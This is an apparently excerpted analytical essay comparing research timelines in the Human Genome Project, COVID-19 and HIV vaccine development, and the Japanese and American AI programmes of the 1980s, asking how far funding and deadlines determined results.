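Biologists first mapped the genome by locating tens of thousands of landmarks, short sequences that each occur only once, and working out their order along the chromosomes. Next they cloned the DNA, cutting it into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 letters and putting each piece into a bacterium, which copied the piece whenever it divided. The landmarks showed where each piece belonged. They then broke each piece into small random fragments and sequenced those until the machines had read every part of the piece about eight to ten times. Finally, a computer joined fragments whose ends matched, and technicians closed the remaining gaps one by one.

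The project required finished sequence to have no more than one error in 10,000 letters. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which ran the NIH part of the work, estimated that the final version had about one error in 100,000.

### What the doubters got right

Many scientists opposed the project in the late 1980s. Francis Collins, who led it from 1993, recalled their objections in WHYY's *25 years later* (2025), a radio history. They thought it was technologically impossible to scale up the slow methods of the time to 3 billion letters of DNA, and they feared the project would take money from more useful medical research. They also thought the work would be so boring that no good scientist would want to do it.

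The technical objection was fair in 1990 and still looked fair in 1993. That year, Collins and Galas reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that the price might reach 50 cents by 1996 as planned, but that sequencing would still be too slow to cover the whole genome. They estimated that finishing by 2005 would require $100 million a year, starting immediately, for sequencing technology alone. The doubters were wrong to assume that sequencing would not get faster.

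| Date | Cost per finished letter | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $2 to $5 | About 2,000 letters a day for one person and machine |
| 1998 | About $0.50 | 90 million letters a year |
| November 2002 | Under $0.09 | Over 1.4 billion letters a year |

Sequencing the genome would have taken 33 years at the 1998 rate and just over two at the 2002 rate. The last line of the table comes from NHGRI, whose goal had been to sequence 500 million letters a year at under 25 cents each.

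Much of this improvement came from automation. Robots took over sample preparation, and software began to score how reliable each letter was, so people no longer had to check every reading by eye. Capillary machines then replaced machines that sorted DNA in a flat slab of gel, which somebody had to pour and load by hand. The capillary machines used hair-thin tubes instead and could run unattended for most of the day. After the public centres began installing new machines in June 1999, their output rose about eightfold in eight months, with almost no drop in the share of usable readings. In the earlier formula for research effort, this corresponds to a λ close to one, meaning that doubling the effort doubles the output. By 1999 this part of the project was no longer research, which rarely scales that well.

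In 1990, capillary machines were one of several long shots. NIH and DOE also funded work on reading DNA with mass spectrometers and with microscopes that can image single atoms, but neither method produced the human sequence. The project finished with a much faster form of Sanger's method. The other methods were worth funding mainly because nobody knew in 1990 that this one would be good enough.

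Some of what the project needed had to be invented along the way. The bacterial clones were one example, because the first mapping projects had used yeast, which tended to scramble the DNA. But several inventions could have solved that problem, and the planners knew roughly what they needed.

### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter told the project's leaders that he was starting a company to sequence the human genome. Venter had worked at NIH and then led the institute that sequenced the first genome of a free-living organism, a bacterium. His company, Celera, had $300 million from a maker of sequencing machines and planned to finish by 2001, four years ahead of the public project's schedule. It intended to sell access to the data and seek patents on some of the genes.

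Celera would skip the map and use the whole-genome shotgun method, in which a laboratory breaks up all the DNA at once and a computer tries to assemble the entire genome from the fragments. Genome Biology (2004) reported that Robert Waterston, who ran one of the public centres, compared Celera's method to shredding a whole Sunday newspaper, and the public project's to cutting the newspaper into sections before shredding it. Repeated sequences, which make up about half of the human genome, made Celera's method risky because a fragment of a repeat could belong in any of hundreds of places. Celera's main solution was to read both ends of longer fragments of known length. If two readings came from the ends of a 10,000-letter fragment, the computer could place them the right distance apart, even when a repeat lay between them.

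The public project reacted quickly. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, gave its Sanger Centre enough money to sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. In October 1998 the American agencies moved the date for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft due by the end of 2001. The following year the project moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000, according to The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project*.

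By late 1999 Celera and the public project had each announced a billion letters, and Smaglik noted at the time, in *A Billion Base Pairs, Times Two*, that it was hard to tell who was ahead. Celera's main paper, *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), reports that the company generated all its data, 27 million readings, in nine months. The public centres produced most of their draft in 15 months, for about $300 million worldwide. The public project had therefore spent most of its first nine years, and a large part of its budget, on work that made it possible to produce most of the draft in little more than a year.

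The public draft nearly failed at a step that no budget had allowed for, assembling the sequenced pieces. In May 2000 Collins told his colleagues that he and Venter had agreed to announce their drafts together at the White House on 26 June, but the public project had no working program to do the assembly. Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, wrote one in about four weeks and produced a first assembly on 22 June. Venter told WHYY that Kent did the work only after the announcement, but Kent says he had done most of it before then.

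### Did Celera need the public data?

Celera's published genome also used the public project's sequence, which anyone could download. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that this made Celera's result neither independent nor a real test of the shotgun method. Celera had cut the public sequence into artificial readings of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by exactly half. The three cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way and reassembled it. Half of the reassembled chromosome lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters, compared with fewer than 2,000 when the same number of readings came from random positions. The even spacing had therefore preserved most of the public project's assembly.

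In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and their colleagues at Celera answered that a single finished chromosome was much too easy a test. When they repeated the test with the rest of the genome's repeats included and some allowance for errors, the figure for chromosome 22 fell to about 20,000 letters. They thought the long-range order came from Celera's own paired readings.

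A later paper, *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004), described an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own sequencing data. That largely settles whether the method could produce a draft of a human genome. Venter was right that it could, though most experts had disagreed. Waterston still objected that the 2004 version had many gaps and was not a finished sequence. Celera never published a finished genome, so its work doesn't show that a three-year, $300 million effort could have replaced the public project.

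### What brought the date forward

The participants disagree about whether the race sped up the project. According to yourgenome, some credit Celera with the two years gained, while others think the public project would have finished early anyway. Venter saw the public effort as a way to fund hundreds of laboratories and thought it had little reason to look for a faster method.

A larger budget is the least likely explanation. The plan assumed $200 million a year, adjusted for inflation, but in 1993 the two agencies received $171 million of the $219 million that the planners had projected they would need. They received about $170 million in 1994, according to DOE. The project probably could not have spent $100 million of that on sequencing technology, the sum that Collins and Galas had thought necessary to meet the 2005 target. Their estimate, like the fusion laboratories' in 1990, came from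 people who were asking for the money. However, private companies paid for some of the technology, and the American total excludes the Wellcome Trust's money.

The machines explain more of the timing. By 1998 sequencing had reached the price that the planners had set as their condition in 1990, and pilot projects for large-scale sequencing had been running since 1996. Competition among the public centres was also pushing costs down already. When Lauren Linton took over the centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts in late 1997, she found that it was about to lose its funding because it cost too much and produced too little. She had turned it round by February 1998, three months before Venter's announcement. With capacity at 1.4 billion letters a year by 2002, the project would probably have finished before 2005.

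Celera's clearest effect was on the draft. The public scientists had considered making one in 1995 and decided it was premature. Once they had a competitor, they moved it from the end of 2001 to June 2000 and stopped waiting for the map. Linton told her colleagues that the Whitehead machines were running out of mapped DNA to sequence, so mapping had become the critical path. She wanted to adopt Celera's method. WHYY reports that Collins agreed, but the project kept its clones and in practice sequenced them while still finishing the map. This meant reading some stretches twice. The public scientists accepted the extra cost to get the data sooner, an ordinary time-cost trade-off.

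So the rivalry probably brought the draft forward by a year or more and the finished sequence by less, but it could not have sped up either without the new machines.

The new date of 2003 was also the fiftieth anniversary of James Watson and Francis Crick's description of the DNA double helix. Congress had similarly chosen an anniversary, the 1976 bicentennial, as its target for curing cancer. But when the genome planners set their date, they already knew the price and rate of sequencing, and could calculate that they needed only two to three times their existing capacity.

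### The last 8%

The April 2003 sequence was complete only by a definition that left out the hardest parts. The goal by then was to finish 95% of the regions that contain genes, and the project finished 99%. NHGRI's *2003*, a short history of the completion, describes some other areas as "difficult, if not impossible" to sequence with the technology of the time. The 1990 plan had referred to the complete sequence of human DNA, but about 8% of it remained unread for almost twenty years.

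Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive. It included the centromeres, where the two halves of a dividing chromosome are joined, and the short arms of five chromosomes, which contain a unit of 45,000 letters repeated almost unchanged dozens of times in a row. A computer cannot place a 500-letter reading from such a region because it matches many positions equally well. Even with ten times as many capillary machines, the sequencing centres of 2003 could not have read these regions, because the machines would only have produced more fragments that could not be placed.

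Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, closed the gaps with two newer technologies. One reads more than 100,000 letters at a stretch but, at first, got over 5% of them wrong. The other reads about 20,000 letters with an error rate of 0.1%. The team could distinguish nearly identical repeats with the accurate readings and span them with the long ones. They also chose a cell line from an abnormal pregnancy in which both sets of chromosomes came from the father and were almost identical, so they did not have to separate two different versions of every repeat.

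The result had 3.055 billion letters and covered every chromosome except the Y, which those cells lacked. It added nearly 200 million letters of new sequence, including 99 genes predicted to make proteins. But the team could not fully work out the order of the repeated units on three chromosomes, so it represented those units with a model.

The project finished two years early by the standard it later adopted, but at least 17 years late by a literal reading of its original goal. The 2003 definition was sensible because it covered nearly all the genes and most researchers could do without the rest of the genome. But the sponsors met their date partly because they could leave out the sections that required a tool that didn't exist yet. Fusion developers can't meet a deadline this way, because a reactor has to produce electricity to count as finished.

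### The price after the project

Sequencing went on getting cheaper after 2003. The figures below are NHGRI's estimates.

| Date | Cost of sequencing a human genome |
|---|---|
| First genome, to 2003 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| Second genome, 2003 (hypothetical) | About $50 million |
| Draft, 2006 | About $14 million |
| Draft, mid-2015 | Just above $4,000 |
| Draft, late 2015 | Under $1,500 |

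The later cost figures are for less thorough work, because laboratories now usually compare a draft of a person's genome with the public reference instead of finishing a new sequence. This explains only a small part of the fall in cost, most of which came from new methods that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Those methods reached laboratories after the project ended.

Waiting would not clearly have been better, even though a draft in 2006 would have cost about a twentieth of what the public centres spent on theirs. The project created much of the demand for better machines, and the cheaper drafts depend on the reference it paid for. Waiting would also have lost researchers six years' use of the data.

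### Medicine took longer

The project's sponsors had promised better medicine as well as a sequence. In 1990 NIH and DOE expected it to help doctors understand "and eventually treat" many of more than 4,000 genetic diseases, but gave no date. President Clinton went further at the White House in June 2000, predicting a revolution in the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Early the next year Collins and another geneticist, Victor McKusick, added dates. They expected that tests would predict a person's risk of up to a dozen common conditions by 2010, and that new drugs designed from knowledge of genes would be available for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020.

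By 2010 geneticists had linked hundreds of DNA variants to common diseases, but most of the variants raised a person's risk only slightly. Companies sold tests based on these variants, but for most conditions the results gave people little they could act on. That year Collins himself wrote that the consequences for clinical medicine had so far been modest.

The forecast for 2020 was somewhat more accurate. In 2003 researchers found that mutations in the gene *PCSK9* caused very high cholesterol in some families, and drugs that block its protein reached patients in 2015. Doctors can now sequence the genome of a child with an undiagnosed illness and often find the cause, and they choose some cancer drugs based on a tumour's mutations. But the drugs that have most changed diabetes treatment, including semaglutide, came from older research on gut hormones. The genome sequence has so far done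 little to improve treatment of high blood pressure or mental illness.

The project gave biologists the sequence of the human genome, but they did not know what most of it did. In 1990 they expected to find 50,000 to 100,000 genes, but they found only about 20,000 that code for proteins. Much of the inherited risk of common diseases seems to lie outside those genes, in DNA that affects when cells switch them on. Biologists could not learn how that DNA works by sequencing faster.

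Collins and Venter both say that the genome transformed medicine, though neither is a neutral judge. Their evidence about research is stronger. Venter told WHYY that a student can now do in 30 seconds what once took him ten years in the laboratory. Collins and his colleagues identified the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, after he had spent five years looking for it. The first drug to correct the fault in the gene's protein came in 2012 and helped only a few per cent of patients. A combination that works for about 90% of them followed in 2019. If Collins had had the finished genome when he started, he might have saved most of the five years, but drug developers would still have needed most of the thirty years that followed.

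## Vaccines for COVID-19 and HIV

Vaccine research is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether funding sets arrival dates. HIV, which causes AIDS, and SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, were both new to medicine, and the US government spent heavily on developing vaccines against both. US regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers have been looking for an HIV vaccine since 1984 and still don't have one.

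### Eleven months in 2020

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the sequence of SARS-CoV-2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May | US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 27 July | Moderna begins its final large trial |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine works |
| 11 December | FDA authorises the Pfizer vaccine |
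| 18 December | FDA authorises the Moderna vaccine |

Operation Warp Speed was a joint programme of the US health and defence departments. It aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. According to BioCentury, critics objected that nobody had ever developed a vaccine against a new pathogen in under four years. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

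Warp Speed paid for six vaccines of three types in parallel. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA (mRNA), which makes the body's own cells produce a viral protein that the immune system learns to attack. Two other companies put the gene for that protein into a harmless carrier virus, and two more used the protein itself. Only the protein type had a track record in licensed vaccines, but the FDA authorised both mRNA vaccines in December 2020 and did not authorise a protein vaccine until July 2022. If Warp Speed had backed only protein vaccines, Americans might have waited another year and a half for a vaccine.

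Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases. They check its safety in fewer than 100 people, then try it in up to several hundred, and finally give it to thousands to see whether it prevents disease. They stop between phases to study the data, partly to avoid paying for an expensive later trial of a vaccine that is likely to fail. Warp Speed took over much of that financial risk, so companies could overlap the phases. One company told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks instead of the usual six months. Companies also started large-scale production during the trials, although they would have had to discard the doses if the vaccine had failed. Americans received the first shots three days after the first authorisation.

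Simunaci reports in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* that Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's chief scientific adviser, said his team had worked out which steps it could speed up and which it shouldn't. A phase 3 trial gives an answer only after enough volunteers have fallen ill. Moderna's trial had about 30,000 volunteers and 196 cases by its final analysis. With 3,000 volunteers, it would have had about 20 cases by the same date, so money shortened the wait by paying for bigger trials. The rapid spread of the virus that autumn shortened it further.

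Safety checks took a fixed amount of time. The FDA wanted at least half the volunteers in each trial to have two months of follow-up after their second dose. The doses were three or four weeks apart, so this would have taken about twelve weeks even if everyone had joined on the first day. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine just under 21 weeks after its trial began, so those twelve weeks accounted for more than half of the time.

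Both vaccines reduced cases of COVID-19 by about 95%, but production fell short. Slaoui's prediction of a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020 was about ten times too high. By the end of January, companies had delivered 63.7 million. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, because manufacturers all over the world wanted the same materials. Warp Speed got its vaccine on time but missed its production target, although manufacturing is usually easier to schedule than development.

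Warp Speed's effect on the date of the first authorisation is less clear. Pfizer took no US money for development, though it had a $1.95 billion US order that depended on FDA authorisation, and the German government helped its partner BioNTech. Pfizer's vaccine was still authorised a week before Moderna's, whose development the US government had paid for. Without Warp Speed, Americans would probably have had a vaccine at about the same time, but fewer kinds and far fewer doses.

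### What scientists already had

Some commentators credited the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development to exceptionally talented people. Greenspan and Pereda (2022) reply in *Pandemics and the English Language* that equally skilled scientists had by then worked on an HIV vaccine for almost 40 years without success. They give more weight to earlier research and to the coronavirus itself.

Coronaviruses enter cells using a "spike" protein, which changes shape in the process. Antibodies that fit the earlier shape are the most likely to block the virus. After outbreaks of two related diseases, SARS and MERS, Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and their colleagues found that a small change to the spike would hold it in that shape. They could apply this to SARS-CoV-2 almost at once, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days after the virus's own was published. The technology for delivering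 the vaccine was also ready. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had worked on using RNA to immunise people since the 1990s or soon after, other researchers had learned to wrap RNA in tiny particles of fat, and Moderna and BioNTech were already testing mRNA vaccines for other diseases.

Neither mRNA nor the stabilising change to the spike was necessary for a working COVID-19 vaccine. AstraZeneca used a spike without the change, and two Chinese companies used the whole killed virus, a much older method than mRNA. All three companies had working vaccines by the end of 2020, though these were less effective than the mRNA vaccines. Several quite different designs succeeded at the first attempt, so the virus was probably an easy target for a vaccine.

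Some of the money governments had spent on HIV vaccines also helped develop COVID-19 vaccines. It had funded research on carrier viruses and viral protein structure, and a network of trial sites that NIH could use for COVID-19, as *Leveraging lessons learned from the COVID-19 pandemic for HIV* describes. The search for a human cancer virus had similarly helped a different field from the one its sponsors intended.

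### Two years, then ten

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the text of her statement that McGinnis (1984), an official in her department, sent to colleagues. Heckler later recalled that Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had helped to identify the virus, had given her the two-year estimate when she asked him. In an interview quoted by National History Day, a student history site, she called it "totally incorrect". It was fairly close for the start of testing, since the first US trial of a candidate began in 1987. The mistake was to expect a working vaccine soon after the first candidate was ready to test.

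President Clinton set a longer deadline in May 1997, when he committed the country to developing an AIDS vaccine within ten years. In his *Commencement Address at Morgan State University in Baltimore, Maryland* (Clinton, 1997), he compared the effort to Kennedy's Moon landing. He admitted there were "no guarantees", but then said it was no longer a question of whether scientists could develop a vaccine, only of when.

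The US government planned to spend $150 million a year on an HIV vaccine. Worldwide spending grew much larger and peaked at about $960 million in 2007, the year of Clinton's deadline. It then stayed above $800 million a year for more than a decade, bringing the total since 2000 to well over $15 billion. That is more than Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020. However, the HIV money was spread over two decades, and much of the Warp Speed money went on doses and factories that an HIV programme did not need.

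### Why the usual approach fails

Most vaccines imitate an infection that people can recover from, which prepares the immune system to respond faster to the real virus. This approach fails against HIV for several reasons.

HIV copies its genes so inaccurately that a single patient soon carries many variants, and an antibody that blocks one may not block another. The parts of its surface protein that provoke the strongest immune response are also the parts that vary most. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) compares them to decoys. The parts that cannot change without disabling the virus are covered by sugar molecules or exposed only briefly as the virus enters a cell.

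HIV also inserts its genes into the DNA of the immune cells it infects, where they can stay inactive for years. A vaccine that only speeds up the immune response may therefore act too late, since the infection is permanent once enough cells carry these genes. Fewer than one in a hundred infected people control the virus without drugs, and doctors know of only a handful who may have cleared it, so vaccine designers have almost no successful immune response to copy. Many other vaccines use a weakened live virus, but with HIV the risk of causing AIDS is too great.

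### The large trials

Researchers have completed or stopped about ten trials large enough to show whether an HIV vaccine prevents infection. Efficacy here means the percentage by which the vaccine reduced infections compared with a placebo.

| Trial | Place and dates | Volunteers | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RV144 | Thailand, 2003–2009 | 16,402 | 31% |
| HVTN 702 (Uhambo) | South Africa, 2016–2020 | 5,404 | None |
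| Imbokodo | Southern Africa, 2017–2021 | About 2,600 women | 25%, not statistically significant |
| Mosaico | Americas and Europe, 2019–2023 | About 3,900 men and transgender people | None |

RV144 is the only one of these trials to have shown a statistically significant benefit, and it barely reached significance. The vaccine group received four doses of a carrier virus with HIV genes and two boosters of an HIV surface protein. In that group, 51 people became infected, compared with 74 in the placebo group. Two other standard analyses of the trial gave an efficacy of about 26%, which could have been due to chance.

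HVTN 702 tested a vaccine similar to RV144's, adapted to the strain common in South Africa. The organisers stopped the trial after 129 infections among volunteers given the vaccine and 123 among those given the placebo. aidsmap reports that the two trials' results may have differed because the South African vaccine used another adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The vaccine produced a stronger response overall, though a less specific one. But the strain and the volunteers' risk of infection also differed, and RV144's result may have been luck.

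Imbokodo and Mosaico tested Janssen vaccines that combined pieces of many HIV strains in the hope of protecting against all of them. Janssen used adenovirus 26 to carry the genes into the body, as it did in its COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA authorised the COVID-19 vaccine in February 2021, and six months later Imbokodo's organisers announced that the HIV vaccine had failed. The vaccines came from the same company, used the same carrier and were tested in the same years, so these factors can hardly explain the difference in results.

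Janssen also tried a form of the overlap that had worked for COVID-19, starting Mosaico in 2019, two years before Imbokodo had a result. This would have saved years if Imbokodo had succeeded, but both large trials tested much the same idea, and it failed.

HIV trials are also slow, because new infections are rare even among people at high risk. RV144 recorded 125 infections among more than 16,000 people over several years, while Moderna's trial recorded 196 cases of COVID-19 in about four months. An HIV researcher may get to apply the lessons of one large trial to the next only a few times in a career. More money can pay for bigger trials, but they are worth running only if there is a promising vaccine to test.

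### Whether anyone could have known

COVID-19 was an easier problem than HIV, which could make the comparison seem unfair. But a sponsor choosing a deadline needs to know how hard the problem is before spending the money, and experts largely knew this in advance for both viruses.

In May 2020, Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute, said that a COVID-19 vaccine was more likely than an HIV vaccine to arrive quickly. His reason, reported in National Geographic's *Fauci* (2020), was that many people's immune systems cleared the coronavirus. He repeated the argument in July, before any large trial had reported results, in the interview *Challenges and Similarities in HIV, COVID-19 Crises* (2020), and thought a vaccine was possible by the end of the year or early 2021.

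David Baltimore made the same argument about HIV in 1997, when he led the US vaccine effort. *Stalled vaccine effort gets new boost in U.S* (1997) reports that he told a conference a few weeks after Clinton's speech that money was not the problem. He said researchers lacked basic knowledge of the virus and, without natural immunity to imitate, were "trying to design something dramatically better than nature". He expected a vaccine to take at least ten years, and several more to reach the public. Drug companies said they could make one in five years once scientists had overcome the scientific barriers, but this forecast gave no arrival date because it left out the time needed to overcome them.

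Other experts disagreed with Baltimore at the time. Jonathan Mann of Harvard blamed the slow progress on complacency and pessimism. He wanted large trials at once, even of a partly effective vaccine, because they might reveal which immune responses protect people. His argument was reasonable, and RV144 later provided some clues about those responses, but such trials have mostly ruled out candidate vaccines.

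Heckler had less evidence in 1984. Scientists had known of the virus for only about a year, and people can carry HIV for ten years before they feel ill, so nobody could yet say that almost no one recovers. That warning sign emerged later, but well before Clinton set his goal.

Natural recovery from an infection is a useful but imperfect sign that a vaccine is feasible. People who survive tetanus do not become immune to it, yet the tetanus vaccine works very well. Almost every child catches and recovers from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), but researchers failed for more than fifty years to make a vaccine. In a 1960s trial, the vaccinated infants became sicker than the others when they caught the virus. The FDA approved the first RSV vaccines in 2023, ten years after Graham, McLellan and their colleagues stabilised the virus's surface protein. They later used a similar approach for coronaviruses.

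Experts were also better at judging which vaccine would be harder than at predicting dates. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 28 vaccine experts from the summer of 2020. Their median forecast for public availability was September or October 2021, and they saw a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail. All American adults were eligible by April 2021. US officials, who had a political interest in optimism, had been promising early 2021 and came closer than the experts, though officials had been wrong about an HIV vaccine in 1984.

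### Drugs for the same virus

HIV drugs provide a second comparison, with the same virus. The FDA approved the first, AZT, in 1987, three years after Heckler's announcement. AZT blocks reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that HIV needs to copy its genes into DNA. Baltimore and Howard Temin had discovered this enzyme in tumour viruses in 1970, and chemists had made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, so drug developers began with a known target and an existing compound.

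The virus soon became resistant to AZT alone. In 1996 doctors began to combine three drugs, because the virus is very unlikely to become resistant to all three at once, and American AIDS deaths fell by almost half the following year. There are now more than 45 HIV drugs, according to *SARS-CoV-2 Portrayed against HIV*. Some also prevent infection. In 2012 the FDA approved a daily pill for prevention, in 2021 an injection given every two months, and in 2025 lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir caught HIV.

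HIV drugs arrived before a vaccine partly because drug developers had more money. In 1997 the vaccine programme was to receive only a tenth of the federal AIDS budget, and companies could expect to sell drugs to patients for life. Drug developers could also use their money more effectively. A chemist can test in a laboratory whether a compound blocks an enzyme, and a blood test shows within weeks whether it lowers the amount of virus in a patient. Vaccine researchers had no such early measure of success because they did not know which immune response a vaccine needed to produce.

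### A vaccine in several steps

After years of infection, a minority of HIV patients produce broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains of the virus. These come too late to help the patients much, but they might protect someone who had them before exposure to the virus. In two trials with about 4,600 volunteers, reported in 2021, infusions of one such antibody did not significantly reduce infections overall, but they prevented about 75% of infections with the strains that the antibody blocked well in the laboratory. A vaccine would therefore probably have to make the body produce several such antibodies.

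Germline targeting is an attempt to make the body produce antibodies that block many strains of HIV. Only a few of a person's antibody-producing cells can develop into cells that make these antibodies, and HIV's normal surface protein hardly activates them. Researchers therefore design an artificial protein that does, and follow it with a series of others that increasingly resemble HIV's own. In an early trial of the first step, 35 of 36 vaccinated volunteers produced the right kind of cells.

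Later studies have taken volunteers' cells further along this path (de Miguel, *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time*). In July 2026, after 14 years of work, researchers reported that a vaccine had produced broadly neutralising antibodies in about 44% of the macaques that received it (Pandey, *Experimental HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study*). Nobody has yet shown that such a vaccine protects people. But scientists can now check each step in a small trial, and more money could help them test more designs at once.

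The US government is putting HIV vaccine research at risk. In 2025 NIH decided not to renew its two main HIV vaccine consortia, led by Duke University and Scripps Research. In October 2026 it told its HIV trial networks to hold off on new studies that would not finish by 30 November 2027, when the networks' funding expires, according to Hull (2026) in *Global Health Watch*. Hull also reported some resistance in new congressional funding bills the next month, but these had not been enacted.

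The success of HIV drugs has made vaccine trials harder too. Researchers cannot ethically withhold effective prevention from volunteers, and when fewer people become infected, a trial has to be longer or larger. In September 2026, a month before NIH told the networks to wait, Gray (2026) estimated that the next large HIV vaccine trial was probably five or more years away.

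## The state AI programmes of the 1980s

HIV vaccine researchers knew in 1997 that they lacked basic knowledge. In the early 1980s, by contrast, the governments of Japan and the United States believed that scientists already had a method for artificial intelligence, which was to write knowledge down as rules, and mainly needed faster computers to run it. An expert system, for example, imitates a specialist by applying if-then rules that programmers have drawn up after interviewing specialists. MYCIN, an early one from Stanford University, used a few hundred rules to diagnose infections. Both governments started programmes of about ten years to build machines that could reason about much more.

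### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). It employed around 100 young engineers, whom companies lent to ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo, for three years at a time.

In 1981 the organisers presented their vision of computers that would reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate between languages. A translation system would have a vocabulary of 100,000 words and do 90% of its work correctly, and people would correct the rest. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the research, still presented machine translation as a typical use of the technology six years later, in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987).

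ICOT committed itself to logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of the usual list of steps, and the computer works out what follows. For example, given that Aiko is Ken's parent, that Ken is Yumi's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. With thousands of rules there are far more chains of reasoning to try, so ICOT also designed parallel computers, in which many processors could follow different chains at once.

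ICOT's parallel computers worked. By 1992 it had machines with about 1,000 processors in total, and some programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster on them than on a single processor, according to its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*. ICOT had also built a parallel operating system and a program that reasoned about legal cases, but not a machine that could converse or translate as the organisers had hoped.

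Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who evaluated the project that June, thought the public had mistaken a long-range vision for the project's targets. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he called its economic impact so far "probably close to zero" but expected it to become enormous, which did not happen. In *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018), Kazunori Ueda, who worked on ICOT's programming languages, also describes the technical goal narrowly, as reasoning on parallel computers. By that definition ICOT met its goal on time. The Human Genome Project also met its date by a narrow definition, but most researchers could do without the DNA it left out, whereas ICOT left out the abilities that had made people want the machines.

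Another outside assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, criticised ICOT for running basic research like industrial development, with phases and milestones fixed in advance. ICOT said it planned each of its three stages only at the end of the one before. It seems to have revised its plans, but it never abandoned logic programming. The project trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a 1992 New York Times article excerpted by Watkins, and this was probably its most lasting benefit.

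### Strategic Computing

Fear of the Japanese project helped win funding for an American one. Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had visited Japan and thought its researchers were behind and on the wrong path, but he later admitted using the Japanese threat "unabashedly" to get money from Congress. According to DARPA's own accounts, cited in Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), it cost $1,000,417,775.68 between 1983 and 1993.

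Robert Kahn, who designed the programme, wanted to pay for better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and then see what they made possible. He thought it rather futile to name the final products in advance, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper thought that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products, so the plan of October 1983 named three, with timelines to 1993.

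Kahn supplied the dates on condition that the plan named no author. He got them by asking experts where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money. Most of these experts came from the research community that DARPA already funded. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, asked vision researchers for a realistic schedule and then "sort of added twenty percent" to their figures. They objected, and he settled for a schedule that they found too hard, though he thought it was too easy.

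The table compares some of the goals from 1983 with the results, mostly as Roland and Shiman report them.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| An unmanned vehicle that scouts 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h on a road in 1987; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| An assistant that helps a fighter pilot with tactics and flight systems | Some useful components; DARPA cancelled it before completion |
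| Battle management for naval commanders | Two expert systems that helped the navy with planning and analysis |
| Recognising 10,000 spoken words from any speaker in an office | Achieved |
| Recognising 500 words in a noisy cockpit | Still not working in 1990 |
| A general-purpose expert system with 30,000 rules | Not achieved |
| A computer doing a billion calculations a second by 1992 | 8.6 billion in 1991 |

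Other useful results came from outside the three main products. A DARPA-funded chip service, MOSIS, let students and researchers email in a design and get a working chip back within two months for a few hundred dollars. In the 1991 Gulf War, the military used a logistics program called DART. Victor Reis, who was then DARPA's director and so was judging his own agency, claimed that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within months. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, points out that this might only show how expensive wars are or how little DARPA had spent on AI.

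### Deadlines before the parts existed

DARPA's self-driving vehicle was supposed to use vision software and parallel computers from other projects in the programme, but DARPA started all of this work at about the same time. Martin Marietta, which built the vehicle, had to give a first demonstration in May 1985, three months before the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got its contract for vision research. The company used mostly parts it could already buy, and the vehicle drove one kilometre along a road in about 18 minutes.

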